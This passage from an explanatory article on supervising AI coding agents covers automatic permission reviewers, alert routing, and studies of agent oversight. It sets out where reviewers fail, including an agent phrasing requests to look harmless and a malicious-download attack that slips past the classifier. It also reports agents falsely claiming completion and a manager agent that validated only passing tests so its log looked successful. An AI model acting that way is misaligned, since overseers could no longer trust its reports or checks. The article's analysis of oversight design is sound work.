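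Baumann and colleagues, whose collection of logged sessions has grown to almost 18,000, found broadly similar behaviour outside Anthropic's own data. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after the agent had finished, by correcting it, rejecting the work or reporting a failure. Language models applied these labels, which were checked against human ones. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, so they may be keener and more attentive than most. Even so, users who objected in about half of turns do not seem passive.

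Developers pushed back just as often when the agent wrote practically all of the code. But in those sessions, a scanning program found that the committed code introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code themselves. The two kinds of session probably involved different projects, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. The gap is still a reason not to treat frequent pushback as a security check, because developers notice when a feature doesn't work, and a feature with a security hole usually works fine.

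The two datasets differ on whether the agent or the user stops the work more often. In Anthropic's study, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked questions in only about 3% of turns, slightly less often than users interrupted, and they note that this is far below Anthropic's figure. The studies covered different populations and dates, and they may have defined a question differently. In both, developers give much of their attention to the agent's results, and an approval screen that presents commands one at a time makes little use of that attention.

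### How automatic review works

If people won't read every request, a second AI model, called a classifier, can read them instead. Claude Code's auto mode first checks each action against the developer's own settings, which can allow the action, refuse it or require a prompt. It then allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which a developer can inspect and undo later. According to Anthropic, nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad rules such as the one for Python, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the classifier.

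The classifier gets the developer's messages, her standing instructions for the project and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to justify its own action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Leaving out the results protects the classifier from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page for the agent to follow. But these omissions also remove useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the developer never mentioned by name, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it invented.

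Anthropic's engineering article describes a version of the classifier with two stages. The first was a fast yes-or-no filter, instructed to block when in doubt. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed the same information again, this time reasoning before it decided. Anthropic measured the classifier's misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
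| :- | -: | -: |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In a working product, the second stage removed about 95% of the false blocks but let through more than twice as many of the unauthorised actions, trading fewer needless alerts for more missed escalations.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes accepted a phrase like "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes proposed for a project) as permission to overwrite the shared history. Under the current documentation, permission to force-push counts only if the developer also names the branch. If the developer writes "don't push", the classifier should block a push that it would normally allow. But it finds that limit by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the message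 when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anything that must never happen.

The agent receives the reason for a block and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the developer gets a prompt, and auto mode resumes once she approves the action. False blocks therefore do much less harm than false alerts to a person. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, a classifier that caught 89% of the dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones would be right in only about 18% of its blocks. A developer who received these blocks as alerts would soon learn to ignore them, whereas most blocks sent to the agent only make it retry.

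OpenAI puts the boundary in a different place. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands but has no network access. It needs approval only to do something outside. With Auto-review on, a second Codex agent decides on those requests. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside the company:

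- 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven.
- After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. With the reviewer, three did.

OpenAI's reviewer also gets more information than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as of May 2026 the reviewer received relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning, and could run read-only checks. The extra information should make it easier to trace a file name or job number to its source, but it can also expose the reviewer to planted text. Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and tool results to its classifier's input and got worse results on its test of unauthorised actions. No published test compares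 the two designs with everything else held equal.

Codex stops the turn after its reviewer issues three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it. Trębacz and colleagues report that, on synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its task and 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks of the main kinds. They also report that their own testers misled it into approving some commands, that it never reviews what happens inside the sandbox, and that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looked harmless.

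### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used its experiment to justify letting the product run longer without stopping. The results may still be right, but they are hard for outsiders to check because the article doesn't list the dangerous commands or describe the testers' tasks. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to outside support is the developer survey, which measures what people say about their reviewing rather than what they catch.

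Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using ones that its safety systems had flagged from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

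This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions to a mode. Developers may keep manual approval for work where a mistake would be serious. One customer in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of case studies on Anthropic's site, leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and checks each tool call by hand. If many others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if their reviewers are more careful. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions containing real harm would fall without any improvement in safety. The grader, a model, may also have misjudged what some users had asked for.

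The case studies also report that at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May contained at least one denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It might be, but at a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions, all harmless, would still contain at least one denial. To find out, Gusto would have to check how many of the denials were correct.

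The classifier's miss rate is also uncertain. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In the later experiment, the classifier let through 116 commands (11%) that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Willison's first objection is the 11%, although he accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. How much the 11% matters depends partly on how much more work people give agents. In the experiment, testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did. If those rates carried over to real work, switching to auto mode would reduce the number of dangerous commands that run unless agents attempted nearly eight times as many. An increase that large is possible,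 since Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and developers who no longer have to watch one agent can easily start several. But longer stretches without interruption don't mean that agents attempt proportionally more dangerous actions, and nobody has published a count of those.

Willison worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks off and no added safeguards. Most of the resistance in this test therefore came from the models, and the test shows very little about what the classifier adds.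 Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier itself by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response.

Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he gives an example of an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop. A software package comes with instructions to download some model files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them also steals the developer's data. The command looks like an ordinary setup step, and the harm is in code that neither the developer nor the classifier has read, so paying more attention to the prompt wouldn't help. Anthropic's default rules block some downloads of outside code, but they let the agent install any package the project already lists, so a malicious package on that list would look routine. Willison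 prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, which works even when every reviewer misses the attack.

Both companies' designs still involve people. Anthropic recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and both products can ask the user when the automatic reviewer keeps blocking actions. This leaves the hardest decisions to people, and testers in Anthropic's own experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands. But those testers were answering a stream of routine requests with no hint that one was different. A developer who gets one request after three blocks has good reason to read it, and so does someone who has switched to manual approval for half an hour of work on a live database. The experiment could have tested whether such developers catch more dangerous commands by adding a group of testers who saw only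 the prompts that followed repeated blocks.

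## Should an agent report routine success?

A developer doesn't have to do anything when an agent's tests pass. If the agent notifies her anyway, she gets the same desktop pop-up or phone buzz as when it needs a missing password. In the earlier example of a day with 100 messages, 70 were progress or success notices and only ten needed her. If the software wrote those 70 to a log instead, she would get 30 alerts, one every 16 minutes instead of about every five, and alert precision would rise from 10% to 33%.

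Raising a threshold usually removes some alerts that she needs. That risk is small here because the software can identify success notices by type, without estimating how urgent each message is. As long as none of the 70 success notices requires her attention, logging them instead of alerting her can't cause a missed escalation.

It is less certain that she would then pay more attention to the other 30. No published experiment appears to have tested success messages from coding agents, so this is an imperfect inference from research on alarms. People who get many false alarms learn to doubt the next one, but success notices are usually right, so 70 of them give her no reason to doubt a permission prompt. She may still learn from them that a buzz from the agent rarely requires action, which would do the most harm if she couldn't tell a notice from a request without opening it. A separate sound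 for requests might prevent much of that harm, but she would still have 70 needless interruptions.

### Noise from software bots

The nearest evidence comes from bots that post automated messages on open-source projects. For *Don't Disturb Me*, Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 people who maintained projects, contributed to them or built bots. Twelve named noise as a problem, and eight complained about how often or when bots acted. One interviewee described a bot that welcomes contributors. If its comment arrives three minutes after a change, the contributor has already left the page, assumes a person has a question and goes back to find an automated greeting.

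Participants also said they missed important comments from people among the bot messages, which is the harm that critics of success notices would predict. The interviews can't show how often this happened. Wessel and colleagues found some participants by searching Twitter for people who had posted about GitHub bots, and such people may feel more strongly about bots than most. Participants disagreed about what counted as noise, since a message that annoys an experienced maintainer may help a newcomer. One participant said developers often dislike bots that post a comment when a status mark or a link would do, which applies directly to success notices.

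In *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice*, He, He and colleagues (2022) studied Dependabot, a GitHub bot that opens a pull request to update a package when a new version comes out. Across 1,823 projects, developers merged 70% of the routine pull requests, half of those within about four hours, so they were clearly still reading them. But many developers set the bot to send fewer. Developers on 336 projects made it check for updates less often. When developers changed the cap on open pull requests more than 90 days after their project adopted the bot, 62.5% of the changes lowered the cap.

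Another 206 projects dropped Dependabot. Only 27 gave reasons; nine cited notification fatigue and seven cited the lack of a way to group updates. About two-thirds of the 206 kept automating updates, using another bot or their own automation. In a survey of 131 developers, 31% agreed that Dependabot often opened more pull requests than they could handle, and 47% disagreed. One respondent wanted a single panel that collected all the updates instead of a pull request for each.

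The same data allow a rough test of whether routine messages drown out urgent ones. The median time to a first human response to a security fix was about four hours when the project was also receiving routine updates from Dependabot, and 12 hours when it wasn't. If routine updates were drowning out security fixes, responses should have been slower in the first case. However, the difference was not statistically significant in He and colleagues' analysis, and projects may simply have been more active while they used the bot.

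Dependabot's pull requests differ from success notices because each one requires a decision, and developers usually act on it. Greenkeeper, an older update bot, may be a closer comparison. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that Rombaut and colleagues found a large share of Greenkeeper's notifications took maintainers' attention without a corresponding benefit. Dependabot now has a cooldown setting that delays and batches updates, so maintainers have fewer pull requests to sort through.

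### Pull requests written by agents

Most pull requests opened by coding agents get no visible response from a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them on GitHub and found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had some human participation. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), which uses the same collection, reports reviewer feedback on 22%.

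In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's, which doesn't support the conclusion that maintainers have learned to ignore agents. A maintainer can also read a change and merge it without commenting, which would appear in the records as no review. The sample is also lopsided, since Codex wrote about two-thirds of these pull requests, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

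On the agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. So the maintainers who responded were partly managing the agent as well as judging its code.

### What silence can mean

If an agent reports only problems, the developer has to interpret its silence. An agent that has sent nothing for two hours may have finished, may still be working, or may be waiting for an answer to a prompt she never saw. It may also have crashed, in which case it can't report the problem.

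A status page lets her check on her agents whenever she chooses. It should list each agent's state and the time of its last activity, and separate finished sessions from failed ones. Claude Code's agent view, described earlier, does much of this. But she has to remember to open the page. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did, so a success notice moved to a log may go unread.

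A digest reaches her without her having to remember to check. One message at five o'clock could list all 70 successes, and its arrival would also confirm that the reporting system still works. But if an agent crashed at ten in the morning, she wouldn't find out until the digest arrived seven hours later.

The best way to catch crashes is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the agent is still running. The agent's software records the time once a minute, and a separate program alerts the developer if no new entry appears for, say, five minutes. Four agents would produce 1,920 entries in an eight-hour day, and she would get an alert only if an agent's entries stopped. The monitoring program has to run outside the agent, preferably on another machine, or the same crash could stop both.

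Deciding what triggers each entry is harder. If the software records the time only when a step ends, a 20-minute test run will set off a false alarm. If a background timer records it, an agent that keeps repeating the same failed edit will look healthy. A limit on time or spending can catch this kind of loop. Among surveyed developers who said they stepped in when an agent used too much time or budget, 63% wanted it to check in when use exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others. Heartbeats are common in server monitoring, but no published study appears to have tested them with coding agents.

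*Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025) is the closest we have to direct evidence on status notices from coding agents. Its participants use software that reads the screen aloud, so they can't check on an agent at a glance. They needed timely notices to know what the agent was doing, but the notices were often too vague. After hearing a vague notice, one participant asked whether to run a command now and which command it was. Another said that anyone who missed a brief notice wouldn't know what had happened.

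But continuous notices got in the way. One participant was listening to a message when a progress notice cut it off, and had to hear the same sentence again. Another worked in other software while the agent was busy and tried to ignore its sounds. These individual accounts don't compare different settings, but they fit the case for a status page, which would have addressed both complaints by letting participants check the detailed status when they wanted.

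### When a finished task needs a review

In the example, all 70 success notices counted as needless, but a finished task can be the developer's cue to start reviewing. Suppose five of the 70 were for work that could not continue until she reviewed it, so that 15 of the 100 messages needed her. If the software logged all 70 notices, she would get 30 alerts with a precision of 33% and miss the five tasks awaiting review. If it sent those five and logged the other 65, she would get 35 alerts with a higher precision, 43%, and avoid the five misses.

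Finished work often stalls at review. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Ehsani and colleagues labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that abandonment by reviewers was one of the main reasons for rejection, along with duplicates and failing builds or tests. Reviewers may have abandoned some of these because they weren't worth the effort, and a better notice wouldn't have saved those.

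Reviewing can also take longer than the developer expects. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analyzed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. And 41% of the surveyed developers said that agents often claimed to be finished when parts were missing or broken. A completion notice is therefore better treated as a request to check the work than as proof that it is done.

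An agent should report success once per task, when there is something to review, rather than after each step. The report should describe what changed instead of only saying that the task is done, because 58% of the surveyed developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

### What current tools send

Codex and Claude Code can both notify the developer when the agent stops. As documented, neither sends a desktop notification for every passing test, so their alerts are closer to completion notices than to the running commentary in the example.

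Codex can send a terminal notification when a turn ends or when it requests approval. *Enable TUI notifications by default*, a change to its code, turned on both kinds, though a user can limit them to one. According to *Codex CLI Agent Notifications* (2026), an independent guide, they appear only when the terminal window is not in focus. Codex can also run an external notification program, but only if the user chooses one, as OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex ignores this setting in a project's own configuration file, so a team can't set it for everyone by adding it to the shared code.

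Claude Code users can set up a hook that sends a desktop notification when Claude is waiting for input or permission, according to Anthropic's *hooks guide*. In July 2025, Anthropic's documentation defined waiting for input as the prompt having been idle for at least 60 seconds, so the input notification works as a delayed completion notice.

| | Reports that the agent has stopped | Reports approval requests | Can the user keep only the requests? |
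| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **Codex, terminal** | Yes, by default | Yes, by default | Yes |
| **Codex, external program (May 2026)** | Yes, once set up | No | No |
| **Claude Code, desktop hook** | Yes, once set up | Yes, once set up | Yes, with a filter |
| **VS Code** | Yes, under a separate setting | Yes, when the window is not in focus | Yes |

Turning off the notices in the first column is risky because an agent that stops may have finished, or it may have written a question in ordinary text and be waiting for the answer. A Codex user who keeps only approval requests could miss that question. Claude Code's old idle message, "Claude is waiting for your input", didn't distinguish between the two cases either. Developers can't safely silence completion notices until the tools report why the agent stopped.

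Automatic review makes these notices more important. Once a reviewer handles almost all approval requests, as in OpenAI's example, nearly every alert the developer still gets is a notice that the agent has stopped. If those notices are rarely worth opening, she may stop opening alerts and miss the few remaining approval requests.

### Would success notices keep the overseer prepared?

A deeper objection to silence is that if the agent does the work and reports only problems, the developer may no longer understand the project well enough to help when one arises. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this is already happening. As agents do more, users write less code and work through fewer problems themselves, so they get less practice at the judgement that oversight requires. They also lose track of the current state of the work. When something unusual happens that the agent can't handle, the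 person who must take over is out of practice and has to catch up first.

The argument goes back to 1983, when Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, and the less prepared she is for the rare cases that still need her. Mitchell and colleagues extend this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Bainbridge's mechanism is plausible for developers, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on self-reports and on an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI help, which is very different from supervising a coding agent for a year.

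They consider the reply that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while a long plan is still running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. They also accept that better tools would help, but doubt that explanations and logs are enough, because users rarely study them closely and the explanations can be wrong.

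Success notices seem a poor remedy for either loss. Reading "tests passed" 70 times a day gives the developer no practice in finding bugs. It might help her remember which agent is working on what, but she could check a status page for that when she needed to. Mitchell and colleagues cite Dhanorkar and colleagues, who found that experienced developers overseeing agents tended to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests. Frequent notices about passing tests could encourage that assumption.

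More information helps when it points to something the developer should do. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a visual interface for overseeing coding agents, cites an experiment on code completion by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Programmers made faster, more targeted edits when the tool highlighted code that they would probably need to edit, but not when it highlighted the code that the model had been least likely to generate.

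Mitchell and colleagues propose a better way to report success, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and then presents all its changes together, so that the developer can judge related actions as a whole. She gets one notice and has to read code to answer it. A developer who reviews five such batches a day will probably understand her project better than one who receives 70 success notices, but nobody seems to have compared the two. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, which would maintain skills that notifications cannot.

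## How can failures be separated from cases that need a decision?

After the 70 success notices are moved to a log, the developer in the example still gets 30 alerts, and 20 of them report errors that the agents have already fixed. A filter that forwards every error would still send all 20. It also would not alert the developer when an agent has no error but has to choose between two readings of its instructions.

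A decision is needed when only a human can move the work forward, which can happen even if nothing has failed. An agent can also hit an error that it can fix without a human.

| | The agent can continue alone | Someone else has to act |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Something failed** | A test fails because of a typo the agent just made | A login has expired and only a person can renew it |
| **Nothing failed** | The tests pass and the request was clear | The tests pass, but the request has two reasonable readings |

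An unclear request that causes no error is the easiest case to miss. Suppose a developer asks an agent to "remove inactive users". The agent could delete their accounts or only disable them. If it writes its own tests, they will fit whichever reading it chose, so they will pass either way.

Software can treat failures and cases that need a decision differently only if the agent labels them differently. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) point out that in current systems an agent that declines to decide may look the same as one that has timed out. Their draft standard for recording work that people and agents share, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, requires that "I should not decide this" be distinguishable from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. The separate label would help with routing, but only if the agent notices that it faces a decision, which a message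 format can't ensure.

### Four questions, in order

When an agent hits an error or reaches a choice, four questions can settle where the message goes:

1. Can the agent retry, or find the answer itself?
2. Does the next step exceed the agent's authority, or would it be hard to reverse?
3. Does anyone other than the overseer hold the answer?
4. What is lost by waiting an hour, or a day?

The agent should resolve most errors at the first two questions. It retries a download that timed out, or looks for the answer in the code, the documentation and the developer's earlier messages. If it finds a way forward that is permitted and easy to undo, it proceeds, and the software records the event. The agent also needs a limit on attempts, because otherwise it could keep retrying and never reach the third question.

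An agent may need a human's decision even when it can solve the problem itself. For example, an agent that can't get into a database might find an administrator's password in a settings file. It could then continue without help, but nobody has given it permission to use that password.

An agent that has no way forward or needs approval moves on to the third question. The answer may come from a colleague who maintains the service, a written rule, or an automatic reviewer like those in Claude Code and Codex. But someone who knows the answer may lack the authority to give it. For example, another agent may know which database is the live one, but it can't approve deleting that database unless the team has given it that power.

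The overseer needs to handle only the remaining cases, and the fourth question determines how soon. If an hour's delay would do damage or leave the agent with nothing to do, the software should interrupt her. If her answer could wait until tomorrow without much harm or lost time, the message can go in a digest. The agent can often make a delay less disruptive by working on another part of the task, or by continuing on an assumption that is easy to undo and stating it in the digest.

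| Case | Usual handling | Exception |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Temporary fault, such as a network timeout | Record | Interrupt if it outlasts the retry limit and stops all work |
| Missing access | Interrupt whoever can grant it | Digest if the agent has other work to do |
| Work the agent can't verify | Digest, marked as unverified | Interrupt if the work is about to be released |
| Missing requirement | Digest, with the assumption the agent made | Interrupt if no assumption is easy to undo |
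| Ambiguous requirement | Digest, with the reading the agent chose | Interrupt if a wrong reading would waste hours of work |
| Contradictory requirements | Interrupt, because someone has to choose which one gives way | Digest if the conflict affects only a part that can wait |
| Irreversible action | Interrupt, and hold the action until someone answers | Record if a standing rule or an authorised reviewer already covers it |
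| Abandoned task | Restart the agent once and record it | Digest if it stops again, or interrupt if the work is due that day |

An ambiguous requirement may or may not need a human decision, depending on the consequences of a wrong guess. The wording of a button is easy to change later. A wrong guess about whether "remove" means "delete" is also easy to fix while the agent is only writing code, but not once the code has run on real accounts.

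No published study appears to have tested this procedure on coding agents. Some of the support for it comes from older practice in industries that have had to decide which events justify interrupting a person.

### Alarm rules in industry

Refineries, chemical plants and similar sites widely use two documents on alarms. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, is a standard. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), known as EEMUA 191, is a guide from an association of equipment users. The guide was first published in 1999, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024).

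ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of an "equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), a guide to the standard, concludes from this that there should be no alarm if the operator doesn't need to respond. It gives three checks for a proposed alarm: whether it indicates an abnormal condition, whether the operator must act to prevent a defined consequence, and whether another alarm already covers the same condition. The last check would also help with coding agents. If an expired login makes 15 tests fail, the developer needs one alert about the login.

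exida's *Alarm Management*, from a safety consultancy, adds that information meant for an engineer or a manager isn't an alarm, and that a measurement can cross a limit and go into a log without sounding one. By these rules, the 70 success notices and the 20 self-fixed errors in the example would all be records.

However, the industrial definition only partly fits coding agents. Its requirement for a timely response applies well, but it also requires something abnormal. A team that copied the whole definition would leave out decisions that arise while everything is working, such as how to interpret an ambiguous request.

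Plants also limit how many alarms an operator gets. Emerson, which makes control systems, uses a target of 12 an hour and an action limit of 18. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, such targets are based on EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and a related international standard, often word for word, while sites commonly choose their own action limits. The developer's original 100 alerts came to 12.5 an hour, only slightly above Emerson's target, even though 90 of them needed nothing from her. A rate limit therefore doesn't replace checking whether each alert needs a response. These limits are also meant for operators whose job is to watch the plant, whereas a developer has other work.

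An average alarm rate can hide bad periods. In one of Emerson's examples, a plant averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, which was under the action limit, but a timeline showed long stretches when the rate was unacceptable. Emerson lists informational messages, prompts and reminders among the common causes of high rates.

EEMUA recommends that about 5% of alarms be high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, according to *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021), a review of research on operators. The review also describes Texaco's Milford Haven refinery, where 275 alarms were active in the 11 minutes before an explosion and 87% of them were high priority. With about 240 high-priority alarms, the label could hardly help anyone choose what to do first. Siemens reports that the refinery's operators gave up on the alarm system as "more of a hindrance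 than a help".

These shares apply to the alarms that sound. exida's *Get your priorities (distribution) straight* quotes a clause of ISA-18.2 on why they won't match the shares among the alarms a plant has set up: some alarms go off far more often than others. A software team should likewise count the alerts its developers receive. A team with ten rules for dangerous commands and one for questions might still find that nearly every alert is a question.

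According to Siemens, an alarm's priority depends on how severe the consequences are and how long the operator has to respond, which is roughly what would be lost by waiting. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a simple version of this prioritization at a particle detector that holds liquid argon. Critical alarms go out immediately at any hour, while non-critical ones from the night or weekend wait until business hours. Notifications go to a phone carried by one coordinator, with email copies to a short list of experts. Critical alarms also go to the laboratory's dispatch office, which has an ordered list of people to call, so someone can still respond if the coordinator misses a text.

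Industry also has a standard way to handle faults that clear by themselves, which is to sound the alarm only if the condition lasts for a set time. Siemens lists starting values of 15 seconds for pressure and 60 seconds for temperature. In one study it cites, such delays and other changes to the settings cut operators' alarm load by 45–90%. A coding agent could similarly hold an error notice until it has used up its retries. Developers would hear about real blockers a little later, but that delay matters much less for a missing password than for a tank about to overflow.

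Before an industrial plant turns on an alarm, its staff are supposed to work out what consequence it guards against, what the operator should do and what priority it has. The International Society of Automation (ISA) calls this step rationalization. A team could do the same for each kind of agent alert in an afternoon. An alert belongs in the log if nobody can say what the developer should do on receiving it.

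### Pages, tickets and logs

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have rules that fit coding agents more closely because they concern software. In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss (2017) allows monitoring systems only three kinds of output. An alert means a person must act immediately. A ticket means a person must act, but can take a few days without damage resulting. Everything else goes into a log, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. He argues that software should do the interpreting, and that a system is flawed if someone has to read an email to decide whether to act.

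The Google book chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* sets stricter rules for pages, the alerts that can wake an engineer at night. Before adding one, engineers should ask whether anyone can act on it, whether the action could wait until morning and whether software could safely do it instead. A page that needs only a routine response shouldn't exist. By that standard, a coding agent should have standing permission to run the project's tests instead of asking each time.

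Engineers on Bigtable, Google's database service, got emails when the service approached its performance limit and pages when it went over. They spent a lot of time looking for the few alerts that needed action, and often missed problems that affected users. The team temporarily relaxed the performance target, switched off the email alerts and used the time saved to fix the underlying faults. Google says this led to faster progress, but it gives no figures, and the team changed several things at once.

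Google says people rarely read email alerts, and recommends a dashboard for problems that aren't yet critical. A digest could easily go unread too if it mixes a question that blocks next week's work with 70 success notices. A ticket is better for the question because it stays open until someone closes it. The digest should keep questions visible in a similar way, by listing unanswered ones first and repeating them the next day.

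Google also prefers to page engineers about symptoms, such as a website returning errors, instead of possible causes, such as an overloaded processor. For an agent, the closest thing to a symptom is stalled work, while a failed command is only a possible cause and usually a brief one.

Automatic fixes can hide a fault that deserves attention. When engineers on Gmail considered automating a routine repair, some of them feared that it would delay a proper solution. The same objection applies to recording the 20 self-fixed errors. If 15 of them come from the same broken test setup, the developer should probably repair it, even though no single error needed her attention. One weekly message counting the recorded errors by cause would show her the pattern.

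### An agent that answers for the human

A second AI agent can sometimes answer in the overseer's place. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* with Reboot, a system of Claude Code agents that translates C programs into safe Rust, which rules out many memory errors. They used it on six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) of about 6,000 to 23,000 lines each.

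In Reboot, the worker agent doing the translation reports after each attempt that it is done, needs more work, is blocked, has crashed, or considers the task infeasible. Other agents check these reports by running the tests and reviewing the code, and a manager agent looks for progress across attempts. If the worker reports that it is blocked, the manager first suggests another approach, since the worker may be stuck or may have stopped when it could have continued. If the worker reports that the task is infeasible, the manager always escalates, because someone may have to change the goal. The manager also escalates after a set number of rounds without progress, typically five to ten.

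Across the six translations, the manager raised 125 escalations. An intermediate agent, the User Delegator, settled 96 of them (77%) and passed 29 to the human, who was one of the researchers. The translations ran for about 291 hours in total, so the human stepped in about once every ten hours, for roughly five minutes each time. Without the User Delegator, the human would have had to step in about once every 2.3 hours.

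The 29 cases were mostly not design decisions:

| What the human did | Cases |
| :- | -: |
| Clarified what the task required | 10 |
| Clarified how to proceed | 7 |
| Corrected an agent that had gone off track | 6 |
| Made a design decision | 3 |
| Dealt with a technical fault, such as a timeout | 3 |

One of the design decisions came after a worker had replaced most of the unsafe code in an interpreter but kept four unsafe blocks inside protective wrappers. The human rejected the remaining unsafe blocks and chose instead to drop two system functions and show a clear error message to anyone who called them. This made the new program less compatible with the original, and the agents had no way of knowing whether that was acceptable.

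Wang and colleagues think that better instructions or retry rules could in principle remove the need for the other kinds of intervention. Their logs support this. In seven of the 11 interventions on the largest program, the human told the agents that there was no limit on rounds or time. The first reply answered a real question, but a standing rule could have made most of the later ones unnecessary. One likely reason for the repetition is that Reboot creates a new manager for each stage of the translation, so an answer given at one stage may not reach the next.

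The User Delegator handled common patterns such as badly formatted output, temporary faults in the connection to the model and resets of the round limit. Many of these probably didn't require a decision, so the 77% may mostly reflect how often the manager escalated without good reason. It doesn't measure the share of decisions that an agent can make correctly.

It also doesn't show whether the intermediate agent's 96 answers were right. Wang and colleagues scored the finished programs, not the individual answers. All six programs passed every test the agents could see, but only 62–92% of the tests in separate sets the agents never saw. Bad answers from the intermediate agent may have caused some of those failures or none of them. A better check would be to have a person answer a sample of the 96 requests without seeing the agent's replies, then compare the two sets of answers. This would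 be especially useful for requests to accept unfinished work, because in several cases forwarded to the human, a worker wanted to stop with some tests still failing and the human refused.

In another part of the study, Wang and colleagues had Reboot translate the largest program in one go instead of in stages. The manager began asking the checking agents to validate only the tests that already passed, which satisfied the rules about the order of steps without really checking the work. A fresh manager did the same on the second pass. The manager and the User Delegator are separate agents, but either could settle a problem badly and leave a log that looks like success.

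An intermediate agent is therefore safest for cases where its answer is easy to check, such as a format error, which will disappear if the answer is right. For questions about what the developer wants, the agent should be able to cite where she has already said it.

### Finishing the example

If the software also records the 20 self-fixed errors instead of sending alerts for them, the developer's 30 alerts fall to ten. If the sorting is perfect, all ten need her, so precision is 100%, and no escalations are missed. If four of the six questions can wait for a lunchtime digest, she gets six interruptions and one digest that day.

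Real sorting will make mistakes. Suppose it makes five:

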